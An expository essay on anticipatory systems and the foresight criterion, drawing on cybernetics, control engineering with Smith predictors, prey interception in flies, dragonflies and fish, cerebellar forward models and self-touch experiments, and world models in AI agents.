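# Anticipatory Systems: Acting on an Internal Predictive Model as the Mark of Foresight

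## Acting on what has not yet happened

An anticipatory system is one whose present behaviour depends on a prediction of what will happen later. Examples are a person who takes an umbrella out on a dry morning and a heating controller that starts the boiler at five so that the house is warm at seven. Engineers, neuroscientists and theoretical biologists have studied such systems. AI researchers have recently begun to ask whether the systems they build predict the results of their actions or only behave as if they did.

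Anticipation looks paradoxical at first because causes come before their effects. Rain at noon cannot make anyone pick up an umbrella at eight, yet the rain seems to be the reason for picking it up. In *Anticipatory Systems*, first published in 1985, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (2012) wrote that scientists had routinely excluded anticipation from study because a system whose present change depends on future circumstances seemed to violate the causal order on which all theory rests. Teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve, had already fallen into discredit, chiefly because people defined it to imply a cause later than its effect, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) observed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*.

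The standard solution puts the cause back in the present. A forecast of rain exists at eight o'clock, and the forecast moves the hand. Let *x*(*t*) stand for the state of things at time *t*, and *a*(*t*) for the act. The paradoxical version makes the act depend on a later state, *x*(*t* + *h*). The solution replaces that later state with an estimate of it, *p*, which a model *m* produces from present information:

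*p* = *m*(*x*(*t*)), and *a*(*t*) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *p*)

Nothing on the right-hand side of either equation lies in the future. In Rosen's phrase, a predictive model serves to "pull the future into the present". A. H. Louie concludes in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems* that such systems do not violate causality.

Mistakes are the best evidence that a later event does not cause the behaviour that anticipates it. If it did, nobody would ever carry an umbrella through a dry day. Judith Rosen gives botanical cases in her preface to the second edition of her father's book. Plants native to western New York begin to go dormant in August, in response to cues such as shortening days, while tropical perennials in the same gardens flower until the first freeze kills them. Growers bring Easter lilies into bloom in time for the market by imitating the conditions that normally precede flowering. In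 each case the plant's behaviour follows the cue, whatever season comes next, so the coming season is not the cause. Judith Rosen also takes these cases as proof that plants contain predictive models, but that is a much larger claim, since a fixed response to day length might produce the same behaviour.

### Three ways to heat a room

Home heating has the same parts as any control problem. The plant, as engineers call it, is the thing acted upon, here the room with its radiator. The controller selects actions; here it is a thermostat that can switch the heat on or off. The goal is the state the controller should bring about, here 20 °C from seven in the morning. A policy is the rule that turns the controller's observations into an action. Very different policies can be used for the same room and the same goal.

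Suppose the room is at 16 °C before the heat comes on and then warms by one degree every 30 minutes, the factory setting for the warm-up rate in a Siemens thermostat.

An ordinary thermostat works by feedback, which means it responds to an error it has already measured. Åström and Murray (2006) describe how the device measures the temperature, compares it with the desired value and uses the difference to run the heating. At seven the desired value rises to 20 °C, four degrees above the room temperature, and the heating comes on. The room is warm at nine, two hours late, because the thermostat had no error to correct before seven.

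A timer that starts the heat at five every day solves the problem for this night, but the householder supplied the foresight by working out that warming the room by four degrees takes two hours. The timer does not measure the room's temperature, so it wastes an hour of heat after a mild night and leaves the room chilly at seven after a cold one.

The Siemens thermostat can also start heating early based on a forecast. It multiplies the number of degrees the room still has to warm by the warm-up rate, and switches on that many minutes ahead. The table shows when the room reaches 20 °C under each policy, assuming its temperature holds steady until the heating starts.

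| Room before heating | Feedback from 7:00 | Timer set for 5:00 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 °C | 10:00 | 8:00 | 7:00 (starts at 4:00) |
| 16 °C | 9:00 | 7:00 | 7:00 (starts at 5:00) |
| 18 °C | 8:00 | 6:00 | 7:00 (starts at 6:00) |

The forecasting thermostat contains a very small model, consisting of one rate and one multiplication. A prediction is the model's output about a later time, such as that this room will reach 20 °C at seven if the heat is on from now. The prediction can be wrong. If the owner fits a smaller radiator and each degree now takes 40 minutes, the thermostat will still start at five on a 16-degree night, but the room won't be warm until 7:40. The prediction set the starting time even though the predicted event never happened. Some products then correct the model. According to Heatmiser's *Optimum Start Explained*, its thermostats keep updating the warm-up rate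 as the seasons change, so feedback from past mornings improves the next forecast.

Real feedback devices can also forecast. Heat keeps arriving for a while after the boiler stops, so a good thermostat switches off before the room reaches its target, which Åström and Murray call "a bit of anticipation". Industrial controllers often do this with a derivative term. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to the textbook, explains that this term predicts the future error from its present rate of change. If the room is one degree too cold and warming by a degree every half hour, the predicted error half an hour from now is zero, so the controller can already start reducing the heat.

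Because the model computes its prediction from the present state, the two equations above reduce to one, *a*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)), a rule from present conditions to present action. Someone following a card that listed a starting time for every temperature would heat the room exactly as well as the forecasting thermostat does, and an observer who recorded only temperatures and switching times could not tell the two apart. If the warm-up rate changes, however, updating that one value alters the thermostat's behaviour at every temperature, while someone would have to rewrite the card line by line. Anyone who thinks that forecasting matters in itself, apart from the behaviour it produces, therefore has to look at what goes on inside the system.

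### Craik's small-scale model

The best-known account of what might happen inside an anticipatory system comes from the psychologist Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). Craik considered prediction one of the most fundamental properties of thought and divided it into three steps. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, translates the materials and loads into numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them by reasoning, and translates the result back into the world by building the bridge. The engineer can therefore learn whether the bridge will hold a train before building it.

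Craik pointed out that machines already did the same thing. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like the sea, added together oscillations of different frequencies to closely follow the height of the tide at a given place. From such cases, Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. The model need not look like the process, but it has to work in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. Because it is not the process itself, it must also fail to match it somewhere. The thermostat's warm-up rate meets this definition as long as rooms warm at a steady pace.

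Craik proposed that brains work like this too. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arose. The thermostat, by contrast, calculates a single starting time and does not compare alternatives. Craik offered the idea as a hypothesis to test, and called the physiological evidence of his day scanty. Later experiments gave it more support. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Edward Tolman's 1948 finding that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which is hard to explain if they had learned only a sequence of turns.

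AI researchers have adopted the idea almost unchanged. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes Craik's model as a surrogate that can run ahead of reality before the organism acts, and traces Dyna, a design Richard Sutton published in 1990, back to it. Dyna combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop.

### Systems that learn

Nobody writes an internal predictive model by hand for most current AI systems, so it is hard to find out whether they have one. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training algorithms adjust these weights when the network makes mistakes, which gives the network internal features that no programmer specified. A language model is a neural network that developers first train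 on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, a small piece of text. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and, in many recent systems, write out intermediate steps before it answers. Part of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that acts over many steps with little human oversight.

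A policy produced by such training may resemble the timer, in that past consequences shaped it but it may make no forecast when it acts. Training may equally have produced something like Craik's model in the weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the question contested and cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who holds that language models of the usual kind lack such models in principle. The survey also stresses that prediction matters most when an action is irreversible. Feedback can bring a cold room up to temperature, but an agent that notices its error only after erasing the only copy of a file cannot correct it.

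### The foresight criterion

These considerations suggest the foresight criterion: a system has foresight if it contains a predictive model and its present behaviour depends on what that model predicts about the future. A system can meet some parts of this criterion and fail others.

An anticipatory system must have a model, an inner process whose states correspond to states of something else. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds that some kind of correspondence is the common theme in the psychological literature. One of its examples is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, whose activity varies with the animal's position. But correspondence is easy to find. The height of the mercury in a thermometer corresponds to the temperature of the room, and few people would call it a model of the room.

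For foresight, the model must also concern later times, and the inner process must reach its result before the outer one does. The thermostat meets this condition because its multiplication takes a fraction of a second, while the warming takes two hours. Craik's definition does not require this. He allows a model to come before or after the thing it models, and its advantage is being cheaper, quicker or more convenient. A laboratory replica of a bridge that has already collapsed can therefore be a good model without forecasting anything.

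Finally, the system must use the model. Craik noted that nature is full of processes that parallel each other, such as the emptying of a pool and the discharge of a cat's electrified fur. Either could serve as a model of the other, but neither does until something uses it that way. A thermostat that displayed a forecast while a timer ran the boiler would fail the criterion for the same reason. One can test whether a system uses its model by changing the prediction, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) distinguished between having a model and using it in AI agents. At each step, the agent could either act in the real environment or first try the action in a simulator, whose result was added to the record that informed its next decision. The agents available in January 2026 made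 poor use of the simulator.

A system can meet the criterion even if its model is inaccurate. The thermostat with the outdated warm-up rate, for example, still acts on a forecast. Rosen likewise set out to study model-based behaviour whether or not the model was good.

The criterion draws on three traditions that disagree about it. In cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues classifies behaviour from the outside, by how much an animal or machine must predict, and requires no inner model. Control engineers and neuroscientists work with forward models, which take the present state and a proposed action and return the expected result. Rosen made the inner predictive model the defining feature of an anticipatory system and found such models at every level of life, down to the molecular.

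### What a thermostat lacks

The criterion is interesting in large part because it bears on when it is right to attribute a purpose to something. Rosenblueth and colleagues took a lenient view, calling purposeful behaviour "teleological" whenever the error between the present state and the final one controls it. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies, while a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition to reach. This definition removed the backward causation that had discredited teleology, and it also counts an ordinary thermostat as teleological.

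Many people think that real purpose requires more than responding to a gap between the measured and set temperatures, as an ordinary thermostat does. Someone who lights a fire at six for guests arriving at eight pictures the warm room while it is still cold, and lights the fire because of it. The thermostat has no internal state that represents the future warm room. With the foresight criterion, an investigator can look for this missing element, the part that an expected result plays in producing the act.

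The forecasting thermostat acts on an internal predictive model. Someone who denies that an ordinary thermostat has purposes is unlikely to attribute them to the forecasting one just because it does one extra multiplication. Foresight in this sense may be necessary for purpose, but it is not enough. The forecasting thermostat does not compare alternatives, and its goal is whatever temperature the householder last entered.

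## Orders of prediction in the cybernetic paper of 1943

In their 1943 paper, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow studied behaviour by comparing what goes into an object with what comes out, leaving aside its inner organisation. Someone who studies a thermostat this way, recording only temperatures and switching times, cannot tell whether it makes a forecast. The three researchers still included prediction, which they treated as something an outsider can see in how an animal or machine moves.

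### The anti-aircraft predictor

The idea came from gunnery. During the German air raids on Britain in 1940, Wiener offered his services to the head of American war research, and he was soon working with Bigelow on anti-aircraft fire. As Wiener explained in *Cybernetics* (1948), aeroplanes had become so fast relative to shells that gunners had to aim at the place where the shell and the plane would arrive together, instead of at the plane itself. A shell could take 20 seconds to get there, according to *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian Peter Galison.

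Extending the plane's present course in a straight line is a good first guess, because a pilot who weaves spends longer in danger. Once the first shell bursts, though, the pilot will probably start to dodge. Wiener thought even the dodging was partly predictable, because too sharp a turn would knock the pilot unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take time to change its course, and a pilot under fire tends to fall back on training.

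The predictor gathered statistics on a plane's movements over the past few tens of seconds and calculated its future position from them. It treated pilot and plane as a single unit, so it handled a rocking motion the same way whether the cause was clumsy handling, a design flaw or the wind. Data from one pilot were little help in predicting another. In Najafi and Galison's account, the forecasts astonished the officials who saw them but never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, which was no use to a gunner. The project was not a success, as Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it turned Wiener's attention to feedback as the basis of purposeful behaviour.

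Wiener and Bigelow also had to allow for the human gunner, and they came to believe that feedback guides voluntary movement. A feedback device that corrects too strongly or too late overshoots, corrects back and overshoots further. They asked Rosenblueth whether any illness did this to people, so that someone reaching for a pencil would swing past it repeatedly. He immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The three then wrote their paper.

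The predictor had the basic elements of foresight under the foresight criterion, since it calculated a target's later position in order to aim a gun. The classification that came out of the project requires much less.

### From behaviour to prediction

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then narrow this broad class step by step. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers while the air lifts it.

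Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time or ..." with something else. A cat chasing a mouse reaches its goal when it catches the mouse. A roulette wheel has no goal, because its makers designed it to be random.

Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake striking at a frog probably moves too fast for this, because the strike would be over before nerve impulses could travel from its eyes to its brain and on to its muscles.

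"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes feedback behaviour as predictive if it extrapolates. An amoeba merely follows the source it is reacting to, and there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards a place the mouse has not reached yet. Prediction also requires sensitivity to time and to at least one dimension of space. In the paper's view, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell conveys only spatial information.

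Because this arrangement makes prediction a subdivision of feedback, an animal that cannot correct its attack oddly does not count as predictive, however well it aims. Yet *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* (2024) points out that archerfish spit jets of water at the place where their prey is going to be, and that salamanders shoot out their tongues in the same way. The spatial requirement also excludes the forecasting thermostat, since temperature is not a place. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow plainly had chases and gunfire in mind, and they acknowledged that each of their divisions picked out one feature arbitrarily.

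### What an order counts

The 1943 paper divides predictive behaviour into orders. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a prediction of a still higher order. The paper does not list the additional paths, but presumably the shooter also has to foresee how the sling or bow will move.

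An order is therefore roughly the number of paths that someone must foresee together for the action to succeed. It does not depend on how far ahead the forecast reaches or how accurate it is. A gunner whose shell takes 20 seconds to arrive and a child throwing a pebble at a rolling tin both must foresee two paths, and a clumsy cat that often overshoots its mouse makes predictions of the same order as a skilled one. A higher order also does not require a model of oneself. The additional path in the stone-throwing case is the stone's, and the count leaves out the cat's own run, although a cat has to allow for its own speed if it calculates where to cut off a mouse.

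Rosenblueth and colleagues conjectured that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably does not permit predictions of the third or fourth order, and that a capacity for quite high orders may be part of what separates humans from other mammals. They reported no experiment. A fair test would be hard to design because their only examples above the second order are weapons, and a dog's inability to shoot an arrow could be due to its lack of hands rather than a lack of foresight. The conjecture also attributes a difference in behaviour to the organisation of the nervous system, which their method had set aside.

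### Two runners on the same path

Under a behavioural definition, an animal can count as predictive without containing a model. Suppose a target 40 m due north of a pursuer is moving east at 3 m/s, and the pursuer runs at 5 m/s.

One runner calculates where to meet the target. After *t* seconds the target is 3*t* metres east and 40 m north of the starting point, and the runner has covered 5*t* metres. They meet when

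(5*t*)² = (3*t*)² + 40²

which gives 16*t*² = 1600, so *t* = 10 seconds. The runner heads straight for a point 30 m along the target's path, a run of 50 m.

Another runner calculates nothing and just keeps the target due north. This requires moving east as fast as the target does, at 3 m/s. That leaves √(5² − 3²) = 4 m/s for closing the gap, and 40 m at 4 m/s also takes ten seconds. Both runners follow the same path at the same speed, and after five seconds each is 15 m east and 20 m north of the start.

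The runner can keep the bearing constant without knowing the target's speed or distance. The runner only has to watch the target against the distant background, turning right if it drifts right and left if it drifts left. A runner who always ran directly at the target, as the amoeba does, would follow a curved path and take 12.5 seconds.

Both of the faster runners head for where the target is going to be, so under the 1943 classification both make a first-order prediction. Only the calculating runner meets the foresight criterion, because only that runner has an inner state that corresponds to the meeting point. Changing the target's speed or direction would not tell them apart if both saw the change immediately, because the calculating runner would work out a new meeting point, and running towards it would again keep the bearing constant. An observer would need to delay what the runners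 see, hide the target for a while behind an obstacle, or look inside them.

### Fly balls and prey

Baseball fielders have a harder problem because the ball's path curves. Brown University (2010) describes three theories of how they solve it. Fielders may have an internal model of the physical world that predicts the landing point. They may instead run so that the ball's image seems to travel in a straight line. Or, according to a theory first published in 1968, they may watch the angle at which they look up at the ball and move to cancel any acceleration in that angle.

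The 1968 theory, called optical acceleration cancellation, depends on a convenient fact of geometry. Suppose a ball stays in the air for a time *T*, moves forward at speed *v* and meets no air resistance. After *t* seconds its height is *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and it still has a horizontal distance of *v*(*T* − *t*) to go. Someone standing at the landing point looks up at it at an angle *α*, where

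tan *α* = [*gt*(*T* − *t*)/2] / [*v*(*T* − *t*)] = *gt*/2*v*

The tangent of the angle therefore grows at a steady rate only for someone in the right place. The table gives the tangent for a ball that travels 80 m in four seconds.

| Fielder's distance from the batter | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m (ball will land behind) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| 80 m (ball will land here) | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
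| 90 m (ball will land in front) | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The fielder should run back if the growth speeds up and forward if it slows down. A fielder who does this reaches the landing point without having predicted where it is.

Mary Kaiser and Michael McBeath, who favoured the straight-line theory, also thought that the brain follows a simple rule instead of computing where the ball is heading. This would explain why outfielders keep running into walls, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Outfielders Use Eyes, Not Head* (1995). The collisions are weak evidence, since a fielder who had predicted the landing point perfectly might also hit a wall while watching the ball. *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use if you want* disputes the straight-line theory and argues that fielders in a later study by McBeath and a colleague were responding to the acceleration of the angle. Neither theory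 requires the fielder to predict where the ball will land.

Predatory flies can intercept targets well without an internal predictive model. For *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller* (2018), Fabian, Sumner and colleagues filmed flies 4 to 6 mm long attacking beads that a motor pulled past on fishing line. The flies took nearly the fastest possible course. Of three feedback rules the researchers simulated, only proportional navigation matched the timing and size of the flies' turns. Under this rule, which most modern missiles also use, the pursuer turns at a rate proportional to the rate at which its line of sight to the target rotates. Robber flies turned at about 3 times that rate, with a delay of 28 milliseconds, and killer flies at about 1.5 times, with a delay of 18 milliseconds.

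Dragonflies seem similar at first. They catch between 83% and 97% of the prey they attack. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* concludes from hundreds of captures that their paths fit proportional navigation no better than several other strategies. *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception* (Lin and Leonardo, 2017) describes steering that looks like pure feedback. The dragonfly keeps the prey directly overhead, aligns its body with the prey's flight, and turns its head to keep the prey in the sharpest part of its eye.

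In *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision*, Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues (2017) recorded from dragonfly neurons that become more sensitive to a small target just ahead of its previous path and less sensitive elsewhere. After an interruption, such as the target being hidden, the region of high sensitivity spreads forward. Dragonflies also turn their heads predictively to compensate for their own body movements. An animal can evidently use forecasts to keep a variable constant, so we cannot tell how it steers just from a feedback rule that describes its path.

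Behaviour alone can sometimes show whether an animal is forecasting or only responding to delayed feedback, provided the delay affects the outcome of the experiment. Martin and colleagues projected a moving dot above trout in a tank and made it change direction abruptly just before the fish reached it. In 112 trials the trout came within 1.5 cm of the dot about 92% of the time, even though they reacted 42 milliseconds late. Simulated fish that used proportional navigation with the same delay turned too little or lost control and overcorrected. The rule that matched the trout's performance predicted the movements of both fish and prey across the delay and then applied feedback to the result. If the dot had moved smoothly, delayed feedback and forecasting would have produced almost the same paths. The forecast starts from information 42 milliseconds old and extends only to the present.

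Human pursuers sometimes predict further ahead. *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* reports that they may change direction before they perceive the target turning, or even when it does not turn. Feedback from the target can hardly explain the second case, because there is no turn to respond to.

### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that almost anything could count as purposeful under the 1943 account. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observed that even a perfectly still object "behaves" under its definition if the objects around it move. The 1943 paper also never defined the "correlation" that an object must reach with its goal. Najafi and Galison recount Taylor's examples of a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, and a brick that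 falls off a building and kills a passer-by. Each object ends up in a definite relation to some event, and the definition of a goal allows an observer to call that event the goal. Taylor also asked whether adding lead weights to a roulette wheel would give it a purpose, and he doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human goals.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. They were willing to call the weighted wheel purposeful, but distinguished it from a guided missile because the wheel is passive and the missile active. They also insisted that humans, as objects of scientific enquiry, do not differ from machines.

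This answer created two problems. The 1943 scheme allowed only active behaviour to be purposeful, so a passive wheel with a purpose does not fit it, and few people would see a purpose in a crooked wheel anyway. The class of predictive behaviour is easier to defend. It excludes both the falling brick, which is passive, and the clock, which runs on its own stored energy but receives no signal from midnight to correct its movement. An experimenter can also test for predictive behaviour by varying the target's course. Unlike the brick, a cat that predicts a mouse's path will change direction whenever the mouse does and keep heading for a point in front of it.

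The objection to studying purpose from the outside is more damaging. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observes that Taylor and other critics mainly attacked this black-box approach and the word "teleological", and largely accepted the concept of feedback. The approach also fails for prediction, as the two runners show, because it cannot distinguish a pursuer who forecasts the meeting point from one who merely reaches it. A generation earlier, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had started instead from the agent's expectation. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he held that an action has a purpose when it happens because it agrees with that expectation. The runner who calculates the meeting point has such an expectation, while the one who keeps the target due north doesn't need one.

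## Forward models in engineering and in the nervous system

The simulated fish that chased a dot by feedback alone failed because of delay, and engineers face the same problem whenever a command takes time to show its effect. One solution is to build a forward model into the controller. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain contains forward models too. Their proposal concerns the animal's internal workings, which the 1943 paper left out.

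### Why delay defeats feedback

Suppose a quantity starts at 0 and a controller should bring it to 10. Each command changes the quantity by the command's own size, but takes effect two steps later than it would without the delay. If *x*(*t*) is the quantity at step *t* and *u*(*t*) is the command sent then,

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t* − 2)

A simple feedback rule sends the whole present error as its command, *u*(*t*) = 10 − *x*(*t*). This would reach the target in one step if there were no delay. Because of the delay, the controller sends 10 at step 0, measures no change, and sends 10 again at steps 1 and 2. All three commands eventually take effect and raise the quantity to 30. The controller also overcorrects on the way down, and the swings grow.

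A cautious rule that sends only a quarter of the error does settle, but slowly and after an overshoot. It works better to add the commands that are still on their way to the present value:

*p*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t* − 2), and *u*(*t*) = 10 − *p*(*t*)

At step 1 the quantity is still 0, but a change of 10 is coming, so *p* is 10 and the controller sends nothing more. The quantity reaches 10 at step 3 and stays there.

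| Rule | Step 0 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 8 | Step 10 | Step 12 | Step 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole present error | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 | −30 | 10 | 80 |
| Quarter of present error | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Error after counting commands on their way | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

This is the idea of the predictor that the engineer Otto Smith published in 1957. In Smith's design, the controller runs a model of the plant that receives a copy of every command and responds without the delay. As *A computational scheme for internal models not requiring precise system parameters* explains, the controller also holds back a copy of the model's output for as long as the real plant takes to respond, so that the two late signals cancel. If *m*(*t*) is the model's output, the controller treats the following as the current value:

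*x*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) − *m*(*t* − 2)

In the example, the model keeps a running total of the commands, so *m*(*t*) − *m*(*t* − 2) is the sum of the last two, which gives the same *p* as before.

When the model is accurate, *x*(*t*) and *m*(*t* − 2) are equal, and only the forecast *m*(*t*) remains. When the model is inaccurate, the difference between *x*(*t*) and *m*(*t* − 2) corrects the forecast. The software company MathWorks compares this difference to the temperature error that someone notices after waiting long enough for a shower to react. If each command has 1.2 times the effect that the model assumes, the quantity goes to 12, then 9.6, then 10.08, so a forward model can be somewhat wrong and still help.

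### Copies of commands

Nerve signals are slow enough for the delay to matter in ordinary movement. Signals from the eye take about 80 milliseconds to reach the parietal cortex, according to *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*, and conduction along the nerves alone takes from about 10 milliseconds in a shrew to about 100 in an elephant. People take 100 to 300 milliseconds to correct a movement by sight, as Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007) note in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*.

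A Smith predictor needs a copy of each command, and biologists had already proposed that nervous systems make one, which physiologists call an efference copy. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt used this idea to explain how an animal distinguishes sensations it causes from those it does not. Turning the eyes sweeps the image across the retina much as a movement of the whole scene would, but only turning the eyes involves a command to the eye muscles.

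An efference copy specifies what the muscles should do, so something must convert it into a prediction of the resulting position or sensation. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, in *Internal models in the cerebellum* (1998), describe the proposal that the cerebellum does this and works as a Smith predictor, with a forward model of the arm and a separate model of the delays.

The review also discusses inverse models. A forward model predicts the result of a command, and an inverse model computes a command that should produce a desired result. In the worked example, calculating *p* is the forward step and calculating 10 − *p* is the inverse step.

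Only the forward model makes a forecast. A golfer's list of how hard to hit the ball for each distance is an inverse model, and it contains desired results but no expected ones. Evidence for an inverse model in the brain is therefore not evidence of foresight under the foresight criterion. In 1998 the better evidence was for inverse models, and it came from a single type of eye movement, in which a monkey's eyes follow a whole scene as it moves. Researchers could reconstruct the firing of output cells in one part of the cerebellar cortex from the eye's position, velocity and acceleration 10 milliseconds later, as expected if the cells were issuing commands. Wolpert and his co-authors acknowledged that there was not yet direct evidence for a forward model.

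### Touching one's own finger

People find it hard to tickle themselves, and a touch they produce feels weaker than the same touch from someone else. This could be because a forward model predicts the touch and reduces its effect. Alternatively, the brain could discount the touch afterwards, once other sensations have revealed its cause.

Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006) distinguished between these explanations in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*. Ten people tapped with the right index finger on a sensor held just above the left index finger, and a motor immediately tapped the left finger with a force of 2.7 newtons. A second tap of varying strength followed, and the participants judged which of the two was harder. The second tap felt as hard as the first when it had only 0.71 of the first tap's force. When the motor delayed the first tap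 by half a second, the ratio was 0.95.

On a few trials the researchers secretly moved the sensor away. The right finger touched nothing, but the motor still tapped the left finger when contact should have occurred. The figure was 0.73, almost the same as with contact. Since there was no contact to feel, expecting it must have weakened the sensation. Ten other people, who made similar movements but never touched the sensor, showed no significant weakening.

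*Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* (2025) offers a rival explanation, in which judgements of self-produced sensations shift towards an average. This could account for some findings on weakened touch, but it would have to explain why the weakening depended on whether people expected contact.

If the brain predicts a touch, there should be signs of the prediction before the touch arrives. Job, Andersen and colleagues (2026) looked for them in *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*. They recorded the brain's magnetic fields while 24 people pressed a lever to trigger a touch on the left index finger. The lever was either directly above that finger or 25 cm to the side, where pressing it no longer resembled touching oneself. They subtracted the activity recorded in otherwise identical blocks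 without a touch. In the half second before the touch, earlier activity in the cerebellum helped more to predict later activity in the touch area of the cortex when the lever was above the finger. This relationship is statistical, and a third region could produce it by driving both.

### Reaching from where the hand used to be

Miall and his co-authors asked 32 people to move the right hand slowly to the right, without seeing it, and then, at a sound, to reach quickly up and to the left for a target. To aim well, people needed to know where the hand was when the sound came. On half the trials, the researchers disturbed the right side of the cerebellum with three magnetic pulses in the 150 milliseconds after the sound.

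The pulses turned the start of the reach about 5 degrees clockwise. People moved as if the hand were still where it had been 138 milliseconds earlier. When 13 people moved the hand to the left instead, the error was about 3 degrees in the opposite direction. When the hand was stationary, so that its old and new positions were the same, the pulses increased the final error no more than control treatments did. The pulses also made people start sooner, but startling noises and pulses to the neck, which might also have hurried them, caused smaller errors.

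This is close to the test the foresight criterion requires, because the researchers disturbed the supposed prediction and the behaviour changed as it would if the prediction were missing. Damage to the cerebellum provides similar evidence. In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged*, a control loop with a Smith predictor fitted the movements of healthy people, while a loop without one fitted those of patients.

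Forward models also have to change as bodies grow and muscles strengthen. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, people moved one robot with their right hand while another copied the movement on their left forearm, either immediately or 150 milliseconds later. After getting used to the delay, they were less likely to say that the delayed touch was more ticklish than the immediate one, evidently because the brain had begun to expect the touch later.

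People also adapt to altered movement, for example when a cursor on a screen moves at an angle to the hand that controls it. *Perceptual prediction error supports implicit process in motor learning* (2026) concludes that the mismatch between the expected and actual view cannot alone explain the unconscious part of this learning, even when the alteration is purely visual. The usual account attributes the learning to that mismatch, but the relevant error seems to involve an estimate that combines several senses.

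### Predicting the present

In the reaching experiment, the prediction was of the hand's current position. Miall and King (2008), in *State Estimation in the Cerebellum*, describe the process as combining copies of commands with sensory signals to represent the body's current state. Sensory information is always out of date, so even an accurate picture of the present requires prediction.

Whether this is foresight under the criterion depends on where the delay lies. If only the senses are slow, the model describes the present. But commands also take time to reach the muscles, so a useful estimate must describe the hand as it will be when the command takes effect. The worked example does this, since *p* is the value two steps ahead. Such a controller meets the criterion, but only over a tiny interval, whereas a person who takes an umbrella on a dry morning is predicting much further ahead.

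A forward model can predict further ahead if its output is repeatedly used as its next input, as in the engineering method that optimises actions over a forecast horizon. Errors then build up. Wolpert and colleagues found signs of this in 1995, when they asked people to judge the position of a hand they had moved without seeing it. People overestimated how far the hand had gone, and the error grew as the movement lengthened from half a second to one second. In longer movements the error shrank, presumably because signals from the arm had begun correcting the estimate.

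There is some evidence of longer forecasts in the cerebellum. *Bidirectional Cerebellar Control of Suprasecond Timing in Rats* (2026) cites work in zebrafish in which experimenters could predict the start of a movement from cerebellar activity more than ten seconds in advance. This does not show that the fish were forecasting anything.

### Imagery as a disconnected forward model

The philosopher Rick Grush, in *The emulation theory of representation* (2004), argues that the forward models used to control movement also produce imagery. His theory starts from the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. In its simplest form,

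estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The gain *K* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. If the model predicts that the hand is at 20 cm, the senses place it at 24 cm, and *K* is 0.25, the estimate is 21 cm. When *K* is 1, the system relies entirely on its senses, as in ordinary feedback, and when *K* is 0, it relies entirely on the model, which then runs only on copies of the commands.

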